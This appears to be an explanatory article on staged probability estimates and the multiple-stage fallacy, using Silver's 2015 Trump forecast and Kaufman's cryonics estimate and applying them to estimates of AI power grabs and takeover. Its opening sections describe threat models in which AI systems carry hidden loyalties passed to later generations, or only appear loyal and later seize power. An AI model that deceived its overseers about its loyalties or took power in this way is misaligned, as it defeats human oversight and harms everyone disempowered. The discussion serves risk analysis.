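# The Multiple-Stage Fallacy in Estimates of AI Power Concentration

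## What does it mean to estimate an AI power grab in stages?

A staged estimate is a probability reached by listing the stages an outcome requires, giving each stage a probability and multiplying those probabilities together. The alternative, a direct estimate, assigns one probability to the whole outcome. Writers on AI risk have used staged estimates for the chance that AI systems take power from humans and, more recently, for the chance that a small group of people uses AI to seize power. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give misleadingly low answers, an error he named the multiple-stage fallacy.

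### Power concentration, power grabs and takeover

AI power concentration is a state in which AI lets one person or a small group hold vast unchecked power over everyone else. This is close to Rose Hadshar's definition in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing *Extreme power concentration*, her longer article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Power concentration is a matter of degree, and today's world is some way from this state. According to the longer article, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy is at most a quarter of world GDP, and the biggest company's revenue is less than 1% of world GDP.

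In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs split the concept into three components. AI has to enable an actor to acquire power, the actor has to use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment has to become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that pulls far ahead of its rivals but keeps selling its services legally would meet the first condition at most.

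An AI power grab is a deliberate seizure of power by people using AI, such as an AI-enabled coup. It is one way AI power concentration could happen. 80,000 Hours describes two others. Economic forces might make a company or country so rich that it can bypass existing institutions, or most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests might erode. In its fictional scenario, company executives end up with AI systems that draft and evaluate most of the proposals that go to a powerful government council. The executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to because they already get their way.

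A successful power grab does not automatically produce AI power concentration. No single institution makes all the world's important decisions today, not even the most powerful government, so a group that seized one institution could still be far from holding power over everyone. The probability of a coup in one country and the probability of AI power concentration therefore measure different things. Either could be larger, because a coup may not lead to concentration, which can also happen without one.

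In an AI takeover, AI systems themselves take power from humans, against human wishes. A power grab may involve much the same capabilities, but the two differ in whose aims the AI systems serve. Someone estimating the chance of a takeover therefore has to ask whether AI systems will pursue goals that humans did not intend, while someone estimating the chance of a power grab has to ask whether a few people will control capable systems and be willing to abuse them. In practice the two can be hard to separate. Someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and hold power until those systems took it for themselves. Hadshar reports that some people find the distinction unhelpful for this reason, or because they think most of the value of the future is lost either way.

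*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people might seize power using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It names three risk factors. First, AI systems could be openly loyal to an institution's leaders. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and a workforce of obedient machines would remove that check. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive might direct a company's AI systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on until secretly loyal systems reached the military. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities and use them to design weapons, hack military systems or plan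 a more conventional coup. These factors reinforce one another. For example, openly loyal systems inside a company make secret loyalties easier to insert, and exclusive access makes them harder for outsiders to detect. Forethought concludes that the risk is therefore higher than it would be if the factors were independent.

### Conditional probability, independence and the chain rule

"Independent" has an exact meaning here, and it rests on the idea of conditional probability. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B once we know that A has happened. Watkins, in *Conditional Probability and Independence*, illustrates it with three tosses of a fair coin, where a player wins with at least two heads. Four of the eight possible sequences win, so the probability is 1/2. If the first toss comes up heads, only four sequences remain possible and three of them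 win, so the probability rises to 3/4. In general, provided that P(A) is above zero,

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the multiplication rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). A second application of the same step brings in a third event and gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Suppose a commuter has a nine o'clock meeting on each of 1,000 winter mornings. Snow falls on 100 of them. The trains run late on 80 of those 100 mornings, and she misses the start of the meeting on 40 of those 80. All three things happen on 40 of the 1,000 mornings, or 4%. The chain rule gives the same figure: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. Each fraction after the first applies only to the mornings counted in the previous step.

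The middle number, 80%, is how often the trains run late when it snows. How often they run late overall is another matter. If they also run late on 90 of the 900 mornings without snow, the overall figure is 170 in 1,000, or 17%. This is a case of the law of total probability, which averages over the different ways an event can come about, weighting each by how often it arises:

P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17.

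Someone who multiplied by 17% instead of 80% would get 0.0085, or 8.5 mornings in 1,000, when the true number is 40.

Two events are independent when knowing about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B|A) = P(B). We can multiply the plain probabilities, P(A) × P(B), to find how often both happen only if the events are independent. The textbook *Probability & Statistics with Applications to Computing* treats this as a special case. Snow and late trains are positively dependent, meaning that one raises the probability of the other. Watkins points out that such a relation always runs both ways. Snow makes late trains more likely, and a late train is also evidence of snow, which fell on 80 of the 170 late mornings (47%) but on only 10% of mornings overall.

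Dependence is negative when one event makes the other less likely. The chance of drawing three aces in a row from a shuffled pack is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50, or 1 in 5,525, because each ace drawn leaves fewer in the pack. Using 4/52 each time would give 1 in 2,197, about two and a half times the correct probability.

### An invented power grab

The same arithmetic applies to a made-up power grab in four stages:

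- (A) One project gains a large lead in AI.
- (B) A few people control that project without effective checks.
- (C) Those people try to seize power.
- (D) They succeed and keep it.

The probability that all four happen is

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C).

Only the first factor is an unconditional probability. The third is the probability that people attempt a power grab when they already have a large lead in AI and nobody can stop them from using it, not the rate at which chief executives or presidents attempt coups in general. The fourth is the probability that an attempt made from that position succeeds, which may be far higher than it would be for a typical plotter.

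A real estimate would also need a deadline and definitions of "large lead" and "effective checks", or two people who expect the same events could give different numbers. Another estimator might also split stage D, which combines winning power with keeping it. And the four stages describe only one route, meaning one sequence of events that leads to the outcome. An AI power grab could also happen without stage A. For example, several AI companies might be level with one another when a head of state persuades the military to buy robots that obey the president above the law.

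### Why people break the question up

For many risks, an estimator can start by counting past cases. Coups have happened often enough to count, and some needed very few people. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to a study that 80,000 Hours cites. But mature democracies have almost never had a coup, and no past plotter had an AI workforce in place of human supporters. The historical record is therefore useful for estimating parts of the risk, but not very useful for estimating the whole.

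When data are missing, engineers and risk analysts commonly break a scenario into parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a hazard to a concrete harm, and reviews the techniques that high-risk industries use to build one. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where several must occur together and with OR where any one is enough. Analysts can then see which steps AI makes more likely, where a safeguard would help most, and which tests or measurements are missing.

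*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the same month, applies this approach to cyberattacks. It divides the risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm that follows. It models the steps of an attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The researchers first estimate each quantity for a world with little or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI changes it. Their inputs for one scenario include a Delphi study, a structured procedure for collecting expert judgments. Computer simulations then combine the estimates into a range of possible outcomes.

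Breaking an estimate into stages can be useful even to people who put little trust in the final number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one argument for an AI takeover catastrophe into six premises, each after the first conditional on the earlier ones. He gave probabilities but described them as unstable, and wrote that he mainly hoped to lay out the arguments in a way that made debate productive.

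Two people might both think the invented power grab very unlikely, one because she expects several AI companies to stay level with each other and the other because he expects soldiers and courts to defeat any attempt. This disagreement would not show in direct estimates, but in staged estimates it would appear at A and D. Each stage also depends on different evidence. The gap between the leading developers' systems matters for A, the rules on who may use a company's unreleased models matter for B, and how far militaries have replaced soldiers with machines matters for D. Forecasters can study such questions separately. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus that gave a 30% chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon system, with no human in the loop, by 2030.

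### The puzzle

Estimating in stages is difficult because the stages usually affect one another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists dependence between steps among the main obstacles to putting numbers on AI risk, alongside scarce data and deep uncertainty. It gives the example of an attacker who sends phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so a simple model that treats each attempt as independent, with the same odds of success, would underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in.

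The chain rule already allows for dependence between stages. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any events, so long as each factor is conditional on the stages before it. The course text *Probability Rules* tells students to be careful about what they are multiplying, and someone who followed that advice and had the right numbers for A, B, C and D would get exactly the right answer for the invented power grab. If a staged estimate misleads, then, the fault must lie in the numbers people supply, the stages and routes they list, or what they take the product to mean.

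## What is the multiple-stage fallacy, and is it a fallacy?

The name comes from an argument about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Trump was leading the polls, and Silver gave him a 2% chance of winning the nomination.

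### Silver's six stages

Silver reached his figure by listing six stages that Trump would have to survive. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped set up, they were "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". In the second stage, voters would start to weigh the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. In the last, party leaders might do everything they could to stop Trump. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage. Peter Bruce multiplied the six halves together in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* and got 0.0156, a bit less than 2%.

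Trump kept surviving. In November 2015 Silver put Trump's chances above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent", and in December he added a note to the original article warning that the hardest hurdles were still to come, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'* recounts. In early January his estimate was 12 or 13%, according to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016).

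By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. He still had to collect enough delegates and win the party convention. At 50% for each stage, his chance of passing both was 25%. On prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a rough probability, he stood at 74%.

### Yudkowsky's charges

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, first published as a Facebook post that month, Yudkowsky used this gap to attack a whole way of reasoning. He defined the fallacy as making an estimate in stages and arriving at a small number, then explained why he thought that number was usually wrong.

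He mainly objects that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. He suspected that Silver, in August 2015, had pictured Trump as he was then, trying to collect delegates the following spring. But if Trump got as far as the spring, he would already have come through scrutiny and early votes and outlasted several rivals, and observers would have learned that they had misjudged him.

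Forecasters who know the rule may still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky argued that people update too little when they imagine a success, compared with when they see it happen, and wondered whether this was a sort of reverse hindsight bias. If he is right, a forecaster can sincerely write "given that Trump has won the early states" and still give a probability that fits a candidate who hasn't won them.

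The next charge is that the product leaves out other routes, meaning cases where the outcome comes about without one of the listed stages. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much for Silver's estimate. But the later Arbital entry applies the charge to it, on the grounds that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. That looks more like dependence between stages than a missing route. Winning the delegates made the last stage close to a formality, so its conditional probability was well above 50%.

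Yudkowsky also thought that people are reluctant to assign extreme probabilities. To get 74% from two remaining stages, a forecaster needs something like 90% for the first and 80% for the second. He pointed out that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them, especially to readers who know that things people call 90% likely tend to happen less often than that. Someone who won't assign probabilities that high can push the estimate for anything towards zero by adding stages.

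The last charge is that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. In *Did data journalism lose* (2016), Sam Wang, who runs the Princeton Election Consortium, described FiveThirtyEight's slow retreat from Silver's six stages as apparent motivated reasoning by people who found Trump disagreeable. Bruce called the choice of six stages, rather than four or seven, arbitrary. Neither showed that Silver had picked the number to get a low result.

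### The conjunction fallacy in reverse

Yudkowsky earlier called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. It breaks what *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls perhaps the simplest law of probability, that P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A) or P(B). People who commit the fallacy believe detailed stories too easily, and the usual advice is to remember that each extra condition can only lower the odds.

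Yudkowsky objects to people who give this advice where it doesn't belong. They take an arbitrary event, break it into stages and warn their audience about the conjunction fallacy, and the event starts to look improbable even though nothing about it has changed. Trump needed delegates whether or not a forecaster listed "delegate accumulation" as a stage. Listing the requirements should change a forecaster's probability only if it reveals something they had overlooked or misjudged. Arbital adds that staged arguments may sound more persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy.

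### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a blog post about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) wanted to know whether to sign up, at about $300 a year. His friends' guesses at the chance it would work ranged from one in two to less than one in a million, and none of them had given reasons. He calculated that signing up would be worth the money if the chance was at least about 1 in 33, then listed everything he could think of that might go wrong.

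The version Kaufman posted to the forum LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, lists 31 possible failures, each with a probability. Some are mundane, such as botched paperwork (3%) or a hospital that refuses to let the cryonics staff in (2%). Others concern the technology, such as a freezing process that does not preserve enough of the brain (50%). He estimated an 86% chance that something would go wrong in getting frozen, 80% in staying frozen and 93% in being revived. With a further 5% chance of some other failure, his estimate of the chance of success came to 1 in 567.

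Readers raised some of Yudkowsky's objections at the time. One warned that many of the failures were correlated, so treating them as independent would make the estimate far too low. Another called it "a strange kind of analysis that can only go downwards". Kaufman answered that details usually lower an estimate because people start out optimistic. Someone replied that if you can predict which way your belief will move, you have already made a mistake.

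Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, went through Yudkowsky's charges one at a time. He had a good answer to the main one, because he had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote to the original post. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, was the chance that it would fail given that society had not collapsed. He conceded that it is "really hard" to fully absorb an imagined success, and counted this as a weakness of the method. He had tried to allow for this by giving only a 5% chance that running him as a computer simulation would be too expensive, since a world that had got that far would probably have cheap computers.

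He saw no serious alternative to scanning the brain. He thought reviving the frozen body had less than a 0.1% chance of working, because the chemicals that protect the tissue are toxic. As for motive, he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before building the model.

He conceded more about middling probabilities. The first version had four entries for "other" problems, which together made failure about 75% likely. Removing them improves the odds from 1 in 567 to roughly 1 in 147. That is still well below 1 in 33, so correcting this flaw would not have changed his decision.

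One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a better case against the estimate than Yudkowsky had. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance of getting frozen and staying frozen. If something that unlikely happened, there would probably be an explanation, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. People would then be much more likely to develop revival technology, so most of the later failure probabilities should be lower. The commenter doubted that anyone could work through all these possibilities for some 30 entries. Kaufman's footnote shows that he was asking the right question at each step, but not that his answers were right.

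The evidence that people will not write down extreme probabilities is also mixed. In December 2012 Kaufman asked five other people on a bus a revised list of 24 questions, and published their answers with his own in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012). Everyone chose an answer before hearing the others. He explained that each question assumed all the previous steps had succeeded.

| Person | Chance that cryonics fails | Failure because the current process does not preserve enough |
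|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 35% | 0% |
| Jim | 80% | 35% |
| Mick | 89% | 15% |
| Julia | 96% | 60% |
| Ben | 98% | 33% |
| Jeff (Kaufman) | over 99.9% | 95% |

Kelly answered all 24 questions and still estimated a 65% chance of success, which requires an average probability of about 98% per step. Evidently, a long list of steps doesn't lead everyone to a tiny estimate. But six acquaintances on a bus are a small sample, and nobody knows which of them is right. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky called the exercise a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick" and said he could make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures together and listing the paths to success in fine detail.

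### What the Trump case shows

Trump's victory does not by itself show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty. It does count somewhat against the forecast, because a forecast of 12% would have given the outcome six times the probability. But Yudkowsky chose the example after the surprise, and acknowledged that it was too late to register his disagreement in advance. Low forecasts that turn out well don't attract this sort of attention. During the 2012 race, Silver had criticised experts for being too dismissive of another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later.

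In a May 2016 post-mortem quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*, Silver wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky." He blamed his reliance on educated guesses instead of a statistical model. He also thought he had inferred too much from a short record. Six or eight earlier candidates, depending on how one counts, had resembled Trump, and all had lost. If a forecaster starts out treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then no wins in *n* attempts gives the next candidate a chance of 1/(*n* + 2), which is 12.5% after six losses and 10% after eight. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was suspicious of a correction made after the event. He thought the corrected probability was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible.

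Silver concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint, even though Yudkowsky was criticizing people who avoid confident numbers. Someone who cautiously assigns a 50% probability to each of six stages and multiplies them gets a very confident overall estimate of about 2%.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, of the New England Complex Systems Institute, thought Silver had still not explained what was wrong with the model itself. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (2016), they argued that each of the 17 original candidates faced similar hurdles, so the same reasoning would have given each of them about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to far less than 100%, although somebody had to win. This objection holds only if the other candidates should also have been given a 50% chance at each stage, and Silver could have replied that they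 should not. One of Wang's readers recalled that FiveThirtyEight had expected the nominee to be Jeb Bush, Scott Walker or Marco Rubio. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam's stronger argument is that the stages are not independent, because the qualities that help a candidate win one stage also help with the next, and winning creates momentum.

The market price in March 2016 is better evidence than the final result because it can be compared with a particular conditional probability. Silver's figures implied that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would have a 25% chance of passing the other two. After he passed the first four, bettors thought his chance was about three times as high.

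Market prices can be wrong, and these were erratic. Political Wire (2016) quoted Silver's own criticism of them. On 1 April, bettors on the Betfair exchange gave Trump a 56% chance, down from about 70% the week before, and put a 63% chance on a convention that needed more than one ballot. If Trump was certain to win whenever one ballot was enough, those conventions account for 37 of the 56 points. The other 19 had to come from conventions with several ballots, so bettors gave him a 30% chance of winning if there was one. Silver thought he would probably lose any such convention. If Silver was right about that and the bettors were right about the 63%, Trump's real chance was not much above 37%, which is still well over 25%.

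Another reason for caution is that Silver's 25% had to cover every way Trump might have got through four stages, including narrowly, while the March price reflected how he actually did it, which was perhaps unusually well. But if 25% was the right average, the law of total probability implies that no more than about a third of the possible ways could have left him with a 74% chance or better, even if he had no chance in the rest. He may have got through in one of those ways, but that is a lot to assume.

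So the criticism of the last two stages probably holds, but correcting them only raises the forecast from 2% to 4.6%, if we keep Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and use 74% for the last two combined. Most of the pessimism was in the early stages, for which there is no comparable check. Arbital accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance, and says the mistake was in what Silver implied about Trump's later chances if he passed the earlier stages. By January, Silver himself was no longer using 50% for every stage. At least four stages remained then, so that method would have given Trump at most 6%, about half of Silver's estimate at the time.

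### The dispute over the word

None of this casts doubt on the chain rule. The mistaken belief that the rule is false has jokingly been called the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

This is why several people objected to the name. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that it invites equivocation, because the fallacy could be either breaking an event into stages or making the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky had pointed to a specific mistake in Silver's case, but in Kaufman's, the commenter felt, the mere presence of many stages had taken the place of an argument. Another commenter said that once a kind of reasoning is labelled a fallacy, people can point to an example of it without showing what is wrong with it.

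Yudkowsky's definition does treat the procedure itself as the fallacy, not just errors in applying it, and he meant it that broadly. He wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and did not recommend it to anyone. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology" because even Silver couldn't get away with it. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from two examples, one of which is disputed. The Arbital entry's own wording is more guarded, referring to the "purported" fallacy and the "alleged" problem.

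Nobody in the original exchange showed that the error is common. One commenter saw no particular evidence that it was, and worried more about people who are overconfident because of crude models. Kaufman asked for more examples, successes or failures, and offered the way businesses routinely estimate what share of people will become customers, which is to multiply the shares expected to complete each step. He said these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. Someone who had made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a large forecasting tournament, remembered the top forecasters using the method "all the time" and did not recall anyone thinking it inaccurate.

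That is one person's memory, but it does count against calling the method doomed. However, businesses and tournament forecasters find out how their estimates turned out, often quickly, and can correct their habits. Kaufman couldn't do this with his cryonics estimate because no one has yet been revived from cryonic storage, and people estimating the chance of an AI power grab have much the same problem.

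The same dispute has since arisen over AI. After Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog responded with a five-stage estimate that put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones and that his later stages remained doubtful even then. By contrast, he said, Trump was very likely to pass all of Silver's stages once he had passed the first three. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replied that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages does not guarantee that you avoid the fallacy. He also disputed the estimate stage by stage.

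## How can multiplying stages make the estimate too low?

Failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones matters more when the stages are strongly correlated. If they have a common cause, the error can be very large.

### A hidden condition

Suppose the four stages of the hypothetical power grab each have an overall probability of 30%: a large lead (A), control without effective checks (B), an attempt (C) and success (D). Here C means that the people in charge would try if they could, and D means that an attempt would work, so each can be true without the others. If the four were independent, the probability of all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81%.

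Now add a condition that nobody can observe yet. Perhaps AI systems will soon improve so quickly that whoever is slightly ahead pulls away and no outsider can keep up. Give this a probability of 25%. If it holds, each stage has a 90% chance. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Every stage still has an overall probability of 30%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the chance of all four is now

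0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.164,

or 16.4%, about twenty times the previous answer.

A researcher who asked four specialists for the overall probability of a different stage each would not detect the difference, because all four would answer "30%" in either case. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) points out that modellers often get their inputs separately, from different experts or different data, and then treat them as independent. It argues that independence is a substantive assumption, which modellers should make only when they can defend it.

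The chain rule gives the right answer here too, but the conditional probabilities have to climb steeply:

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | Probability of getting this far | Probability that the hidden condition holds, if we get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 21% | 96% |
| C | 87% | 18.3% | 99.6% |
| D | 90% | 16.4% | 99.95% |

Each stage that happens is evidence that the hidden condition holds, so the next stage becomes more likely. Most of the change comes early, with the first success raising the probability of the hidden condition from 25% to 75% and the probability of B from 30% to 70%.

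Updating too little, the mistake Yudkowsky complains about, can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a forecaster knows the rule but moves each of the last three probabilities only halfway from 30% to the correct value, giving 50%, 59% and 60%. Her answer is 5.3%, less than a third of the correct one, even though she made a large adjustment to each of the three.

The size of the error depends on how much the hidden condition matters. If each stage has a 60% chance when the condition holds and a 20% chance when it doesn't, each stage's overall probability is again 30%, but the chance of all four is only 3.4%. That is about four times the estimate that assumes independence, rather than twenty times.

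At the other extreme, a jar holds jelly beans that are all the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times puts the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row at about 2 in 10⁴⁸. The correct answer is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, all the others must be.

### How far wrong can independence be?

Even without knowing how the stages depend on one another, we can put limits on the answer. For *n* events, the probability that all of them happen lies between

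max(0, sum of the probabilities − (*n* − 1)) and the smallest single probability.

These limits are called the Fréchet inequalities. The upper limit holds because four stages cannot all happen more often than the least likely one does. The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of failure. If two stages have probabilities of 70% and 80%, the chance that at least one fails is at most 30% + 20% = 50%, so the chance that both happen is at least 50%.

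If four stages each have a 30% probability, the probability that all four happen can be anywhere from 0 to 30%. It is 30% if the stages always happen together, and it can fall to zero if they make each other less likely. Assuming independence gives 0.81%, very near the bottom of the range. For four stages at 90%, the range is 60% to 90% and independence gives 65.6%, so positive dependence can raise the result by a factor of 1.4 at most. For four stages at 10%, the factor could be as high as 1,000. Ignoring positive dependence can therefore lower the estimate by the largest factor when the stages are unlikely.

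At the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering her two babies, a medical expert took an estimate of how often sudden infant death occurs in families like hers, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society (2002) called the calculation invalid because it required the deaths to arise independently within families. A court quashed Clark's conviction in 2003. The mathematics magazine Plus started from a rate of 1 in 1,303 for a first death and a rough figure of 1 in 100 for a second death after a first, and got about 1 in 130,000. With 650,000 births a year in England and Wales, that implies about five such families a year, while the figure given at the trial implies about one a century. A charity in the field heard of one or two such cases a year.

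Dependence explains only part of the gap between 1 in 73 million and 1 in 130,000, because the two calculations also started from different rates. Squaring the second calculation's starting rate, 1 in 1,303, gives about 1 in 1.7 million, so dependence accounts for a factor of about 13.

Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, provides a better example, because this time its forecasters allowed for dependence and many readers probably didn't. On the morning of the 2016 presidential election, it gave Trump a 23% chance of winning Pennsylvania, 21.1% in Michigan and 16.5% in Wisconsin. He won all three. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 in 125. In *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine Chance, Arnold Barnett of MIT recalculated the odds on the assumption that the states tended to move together. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had chosen the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 elections.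 If they had a 10/12 chance of agreeing again, the forecasts imply an 11.4% chance that Trump would win both, against 3.8% under independence. Winning Pennsylvania would then raise his chance in Wisconsin from 16.5% to about 50%. Michigan had voted with the other two every time they agreed. Barnett estimated Trump's chance of winning all three at roughly 1 in 9.

He called these calculations approximate, and twelve elections is a small sample. But even a much weaker link between the states would make 1 in 125 far too low.

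The same error can make safeguards look better than they are. A power grab that needs four stages faces four obstacles, and it succeeds only if all of them fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems built from AI agents, contrasts systems in which every part must work with systems that have backups. When every part must work, positive dependence makes success more likely than the independent calculation suggests, so assuming independence is cautious. When there are backups, positive dependence makes success less likely than that calculation suggests, because the parts tend to fail together.

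The paper reports measured associations between 0.58 and 0.92, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. With an association of 0.58, both fail 6.2% of the time, and with 0.92, 9.3%. The effect can be smaller. In the paper's example of a system that fails when two of its three parts fail, the probability of failure rises only from about 34% to 37%.

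### Middling probabilities

Even when the stages are independent, the product will be too low if the forecaster won't give high enough probabilities. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 90%, and someone describes it as 24 stages that must all happen. A forecaster who gives each stage 95% will get 29%. To get 90%, she would need to give each stage about 99.6%.

Few people can tell 95% from 99.6% by feel. Both mean "almost certainly", but the first allows for failure one time in 20 and the second about one time in 230. A forecaster who refuses to go above some ceiling also puts a ceiling on the final answer:

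| Highest probability given to any stage | 4 stages | 10 stages | 24 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 8% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 79% |

With ten stages and a ceiling of 80%, the answer can't exceed 11% whatever the subject is. Four stages leave much more room.

A low product can still be correct. If 24 independent stages really do have a 95% chance each, then 29% is the right estimate. But small errors at each stage produce a large overall error if they all go in the same direction, and that error grows with the number of stages.

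Reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the estimate more when the stages are positively dependent, because the correct conditional probabilities are then often high. In the hidden-condition example, the last two conditional probabilities were 87% and 90%. A forecaster who understood the example perfectly but never gave any stage more than 70% would get an overall estimate of 10.3% instead of 16.4%.

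### Omitted routes and stages that are not required

Multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the probability that every listed stage happens. That equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome needs all of them. With four stages, there are 16 combinations of stages happening or not happening, and the product covers only the one in which all four happen.

In the invented power grab, stage A is the weak point, since a head of state might seize power without it. Say a large lead has a 30% chance, a power grab has a 20% chance if there is such a lead, and a 5% chance if there isn't. The law of total probability gives

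0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095.

A staged estimate that begins with the lead includes only the first term, 6%, and implicitly sets the second to zero. The second term matters more when the supposedly necessary stage is less likely, because it then covers more of the possibilities.

The other way to repair the estimate is to work out each route separately and combine them. Routes can overlap. A president might seize power with the help of the leading AI company, and we could count that under either heading. For two routes the addition rule is

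P(R₁ or R₂) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) − P(R₁ and R₂).

If the company route has a 6% chance, the head-of-state route has a 5% chance, and the chance of both is 1%, then the chance of at least one is 10%. In general, the combined chance is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum of the chances of all the routes.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* gives an example of numbers that break the rule. Someone might put the chance of war at 50%, the chance of war with Russia at 50%, and the chance of war with China at 50%. All three can be right only if the chance of war with both is also 50%, which means that the country would never fight one without the other.

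Positive dependence makes it more likely that all of several stages happen, but less likely that at least one of several routes does. On election day in 2016, Trump needed only one of the three states, given what he won elsewhere. If the three results had been independent, his chance of winning at least one would have been 49%. Taking their dependence into account, Barnett put it at about 1 in 3, close to the 28.6% chance that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump of winning the presidency. So a forecaster who finds several new routes to a power grab that all depend on the same rapid progress in AI should raise the estimate by less than if the routes were unrelated.

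### Evidence for a rival view of the world

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post by the user AronT, argues that people blame low estimates too much on omitted routes and too little on dependence between stages. AronT was about 75% confident in the post's claims. The common assertion that staged estimates come out too low in practice rests on arguments about how people reason, and AronT had seen no good evidence for it.

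One part of it concerns general beliefs that influence many answers at once. Someone who doubts that commercial incentives overcome caution will give low probabilities both to companies building dangerous systems and to their using them carelessly. Told to assume that the companies have built the systems, he changes his mind about that fact but not about incentives, so his next answer is still too low. (AronT also points to correlations among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, while placing almost no trust in them.)

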